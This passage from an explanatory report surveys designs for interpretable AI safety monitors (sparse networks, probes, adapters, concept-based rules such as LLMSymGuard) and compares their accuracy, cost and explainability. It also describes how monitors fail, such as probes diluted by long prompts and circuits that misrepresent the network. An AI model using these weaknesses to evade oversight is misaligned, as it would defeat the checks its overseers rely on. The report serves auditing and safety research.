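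Another circuit let the researchers predict mistakes they hadn't yet seen, which an auditor needs to do before deployment. The network decided how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. If that was right, a long list should dilute the signal and make the network close too few brackets. The full network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Safety monitors can have the same weakness. One of the probes that Cunningham and colleagues tested averages the vectors of all tokens, and it did worse than even their smallest classifier because a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage.

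When Gao and colleagues widened these networks but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the networks predicted code better and their circuits got smaller. The wider networks had fewer connections per neuron on average, so they couldn't use the extra neurons as freely as an ordinary network could.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. If that ratio held for monitors, a sparse counterpart to a 22-million-parameter monitor would need as much computation to run as an ordinary model with 2.2 to 22 billion parameters. Making a network sparser without making it larger also made its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues have not yet gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A sparse monitor could perhaps work within that limit, though it would be too small for a chatbot.

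The clearest examples are three circuits that Gao and colleagues chose because they looked simple. Working through each one by hand took about a day. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

### Can a readable circuit be wrong?

A circuit can be small and easy to read but still misrepresent the network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with networks trained on simple stories. The sparse networks usually had smaller circuits, as before. Drori then looked for a circuit that did an absurd task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The method found one with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 parts.

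Drori also tested sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". If the two names always have opposite genders, a shortcut that chooses the opposite of the second person's gender works as well as matching the first person's gender. The full network was right 81% of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. But when Drori extracted circuits from it 100 times using only opposite-gender sentences, many of the circuits that did the task well used the shortcut and failed almost completely on same-gender sentences.

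An auditor could make the same mistake with a monitor. If every harmful example used to extract a circuit mentions a poison and no harmless one does, the auditor might find a neat circuit that detects poisons even though the monitor responds to threats. Drori blames the method of removing parts rather than sparse training, and used a harsher version that sets removed parts to zero. A better method might therefore find faithful circuits in the same networks.

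Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without extracting circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a collection of texts the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost accuracy, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

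They repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably:

| Network | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (from Drori) | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories (from Drori) | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text (Pythia-70M) | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two networks, which have the same architecture and training texts. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable explanation, but roughly nine in ten of the weights left in the sparse network still had none. The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching models changed a less strict version of the score by up to 30 percentage points, but didn't change the order of the four networks.

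Many of the unexplained weights may have a clear role that these rules can't express. The rules are mostly based on a token and its neighbours, so they could describe "the word 'gas' after 'toxic'" but not "wants to hurt someone". They also describe when a weight matters but not what it does. An auditor with a reliable rule for every weight would still have to work out how the weights combine to produce a verdict.

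### Networks with few active neurons

Developers can also limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active for each token pass anything on. The vectors between layers are 256 wide, narrower than in the smallest monitors. By a rough calculation, the layers hold about 22 million parameters, the same as the smallest monitors.

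They scored the neurons much as Bills and colleagues did. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict whether other texts activated that neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, equally good at predicting text | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same number of neurons | 8,192 | 0.667 |
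| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Adding neurons to an ordinary model seems to have made it slightly easier to interpret, but limiting how many were active helped much more. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary one to predict text equally well. For 14 of 15 prompts, Korznikov and colleagues could explain the sparse model's prediction with a circuit of at most 50 neurons, which gave the model's answer at least 95% of its original probability. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

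They also compressed one of the sparse layers into an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons by training the smaller layer to copy the sparse layer's outputs. About 150 of the original neurons then accounted for 80% of what activated each new one. One new neuron responded to body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. This is close to what the theory of superposition predicts, and it happened in a model of natural language. A compact monitor trained to copy a larger one might develop similarly mixed neurons.

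Because the sparse layer's real parts are known, it can also be used to test SAEs unusually directly. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE with exactly the right number of candidate and active features. On average, the real neurons' directions had a similarity of only 0.465 to their closest match in the SAE, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to reproduce what a layer does to its input, reached 0.709. If SAEs behave similarly on real monitors, an auditor who uses an SAE to interpret a probe or an ordinary monitor could get a misleading list of features, even when the network has clear ones.

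These sparse networks predict code or stories, and none is a safety monitor. The tasks with the clearest circuits are much simpler than telling a student from a poisoner. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an online discussion, says that removing weights guarantees sparse interactions, but "at a terrible cost" in training.

Gao and colleagues suggest a way to limit that drawback. A developer could keep an ordinary network and train a sparse one to mirror it on a narrow range of texts, such as those where a model decides whether to refuse. Linear maps, called bridges, translate activations between the two. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and made the ordinary network much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker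 effect. An operator could similarly run an efficient monitor every day and examine its sparse counterpart only during an audit, but the auditor would have to check that the two worked the same way.

### Deciding through named concepts

A monitor could also score each text on a list of concepts that people have chosen, then compute its verdict from those scores alone. For the bleach question, it might report 0.9 for "names a toxic gas", 0.8 for "asks for a quantity" and 0.1 for "wants to hurt someone". A reviewer could compare these scores with the operator's policy.

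This works only if the scores mean what their names suggest. Suppose the monitor learns to score "asks for a quantity" at 0.8 when a question sounds like coursework and 0.9 when it doesn't. The final step could use that difference as a sign of the user's intentions, but the explanation would refer only to quantities. A signal's strength can carry this kind of extra information, as in the sparse network that stored the number of nested brackets in the strength of a single signal. An auditor could check for this by rounding every score to 0 or 1. If many verdicts change, the monitor was relying on more than whether each concept was present.

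Information can also bypass the concepts. No list of concepts covers every kind of harm, so a developer might let the final step use the network's ordinary activations as well. That would probably improve the verdicts, but part of each score would no longer come from named concepts. The auditor could measure how large that part is for each text and how often it decides the verdict.

Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, built a monitor from SAE features instead of a list of concepts written in advance. They trained an SAE on the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a general chat model, using 1,500 harmful prompts. Of its 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to keep. They then discarded 339 of these because they mostly responded to common words or stock phrases. One responded to "here" in an opening phrase that the researchers had added to every prompt. They used the remaining 134 as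 the monitor's concepts.

The best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of those features are strongly active on the same token. It caught 79% of 250 harmful prompts but also blocked 22% of 250 harmless ones. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught only 39% and blocked no harmless prompts. Aswal and Hudelot tried many settings and reported the best, so the rule might do worse on new prompts. Even at these rates, an operator could hardly use the rule on a public chatbot, where most prompts are harmless.

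Every verdict from this rule has a complete explanation, because the auditor can list the features and the token that triggered a block. If exactly eight were active and no other token reached eight, removing any one would reverse the verdict. But all 134 features responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 of them responded to "illegal and dangerous activities". The student might learn that eight features were active on "gas" and still not know which kind of harm the question was flagged for. The monitor also reads the first layer, where the network has barely combined words, so it may have no feature for something as complicated as intent.

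### Comparing the designs

Only the ordinary monitor, the probe and the adapters were tested on the same texts. The other rows in this table come from different tests, so the table outlines the trade-offs but does not rank the designs.

| Design | Detecting harm | Running cost | Explaining one verdict | Predicting other verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compact monitor | Close to larger monitors on some tests, weak on others | Low | Simple final step, but its features may overlap | Testing many texts is cheap |
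| Linear probe | As good or better in the shared tests | Almost nothing extra | Can show where the score rose, but the features belong to the watched model | Requires understanding the watched model |
| Adapter | Best of the low-cost options in the shared tests | Under 1% extra | Harder, because it combines two networks | Requires understanding both networks |
| Sparse network | Untested in these studies | Very high with few weights; many extra neurons with few active ones | Short circuits for simple tasks, if they are faithful | Has predicted some mistakes on new inputs |
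| Concept rules | Catches many harmful prompts but blocks too many harmless ones | A 1-billion-parameter model plus an SAE, unless the chatbot already supplies the activations | Complete list of triggers, but their meanings are mixed | May miss any harm without a concept |

A probe adds almost no computation only because the chatbot has already processed the text, so an auditor can underestimate how much computation it takes to test one. If the auditor deletes a word, the chatbot has to process the new version before the probe can score it. With an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, each of these tests needs hundreds of times as much computation as on the smallest monitors. Deleting one or two words at a time is still practical for a single appeal, but trying every combination of deletions would be much harder to justify.

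Probes and adapters also make old decisions harder to revisit. If a user complains six months after a block, an operator with a standalone monitor needs only the text and a copy of that monitor. With a probe or an adapter, the operator also needs the exact version of the chatbot that was running at the time of the block.
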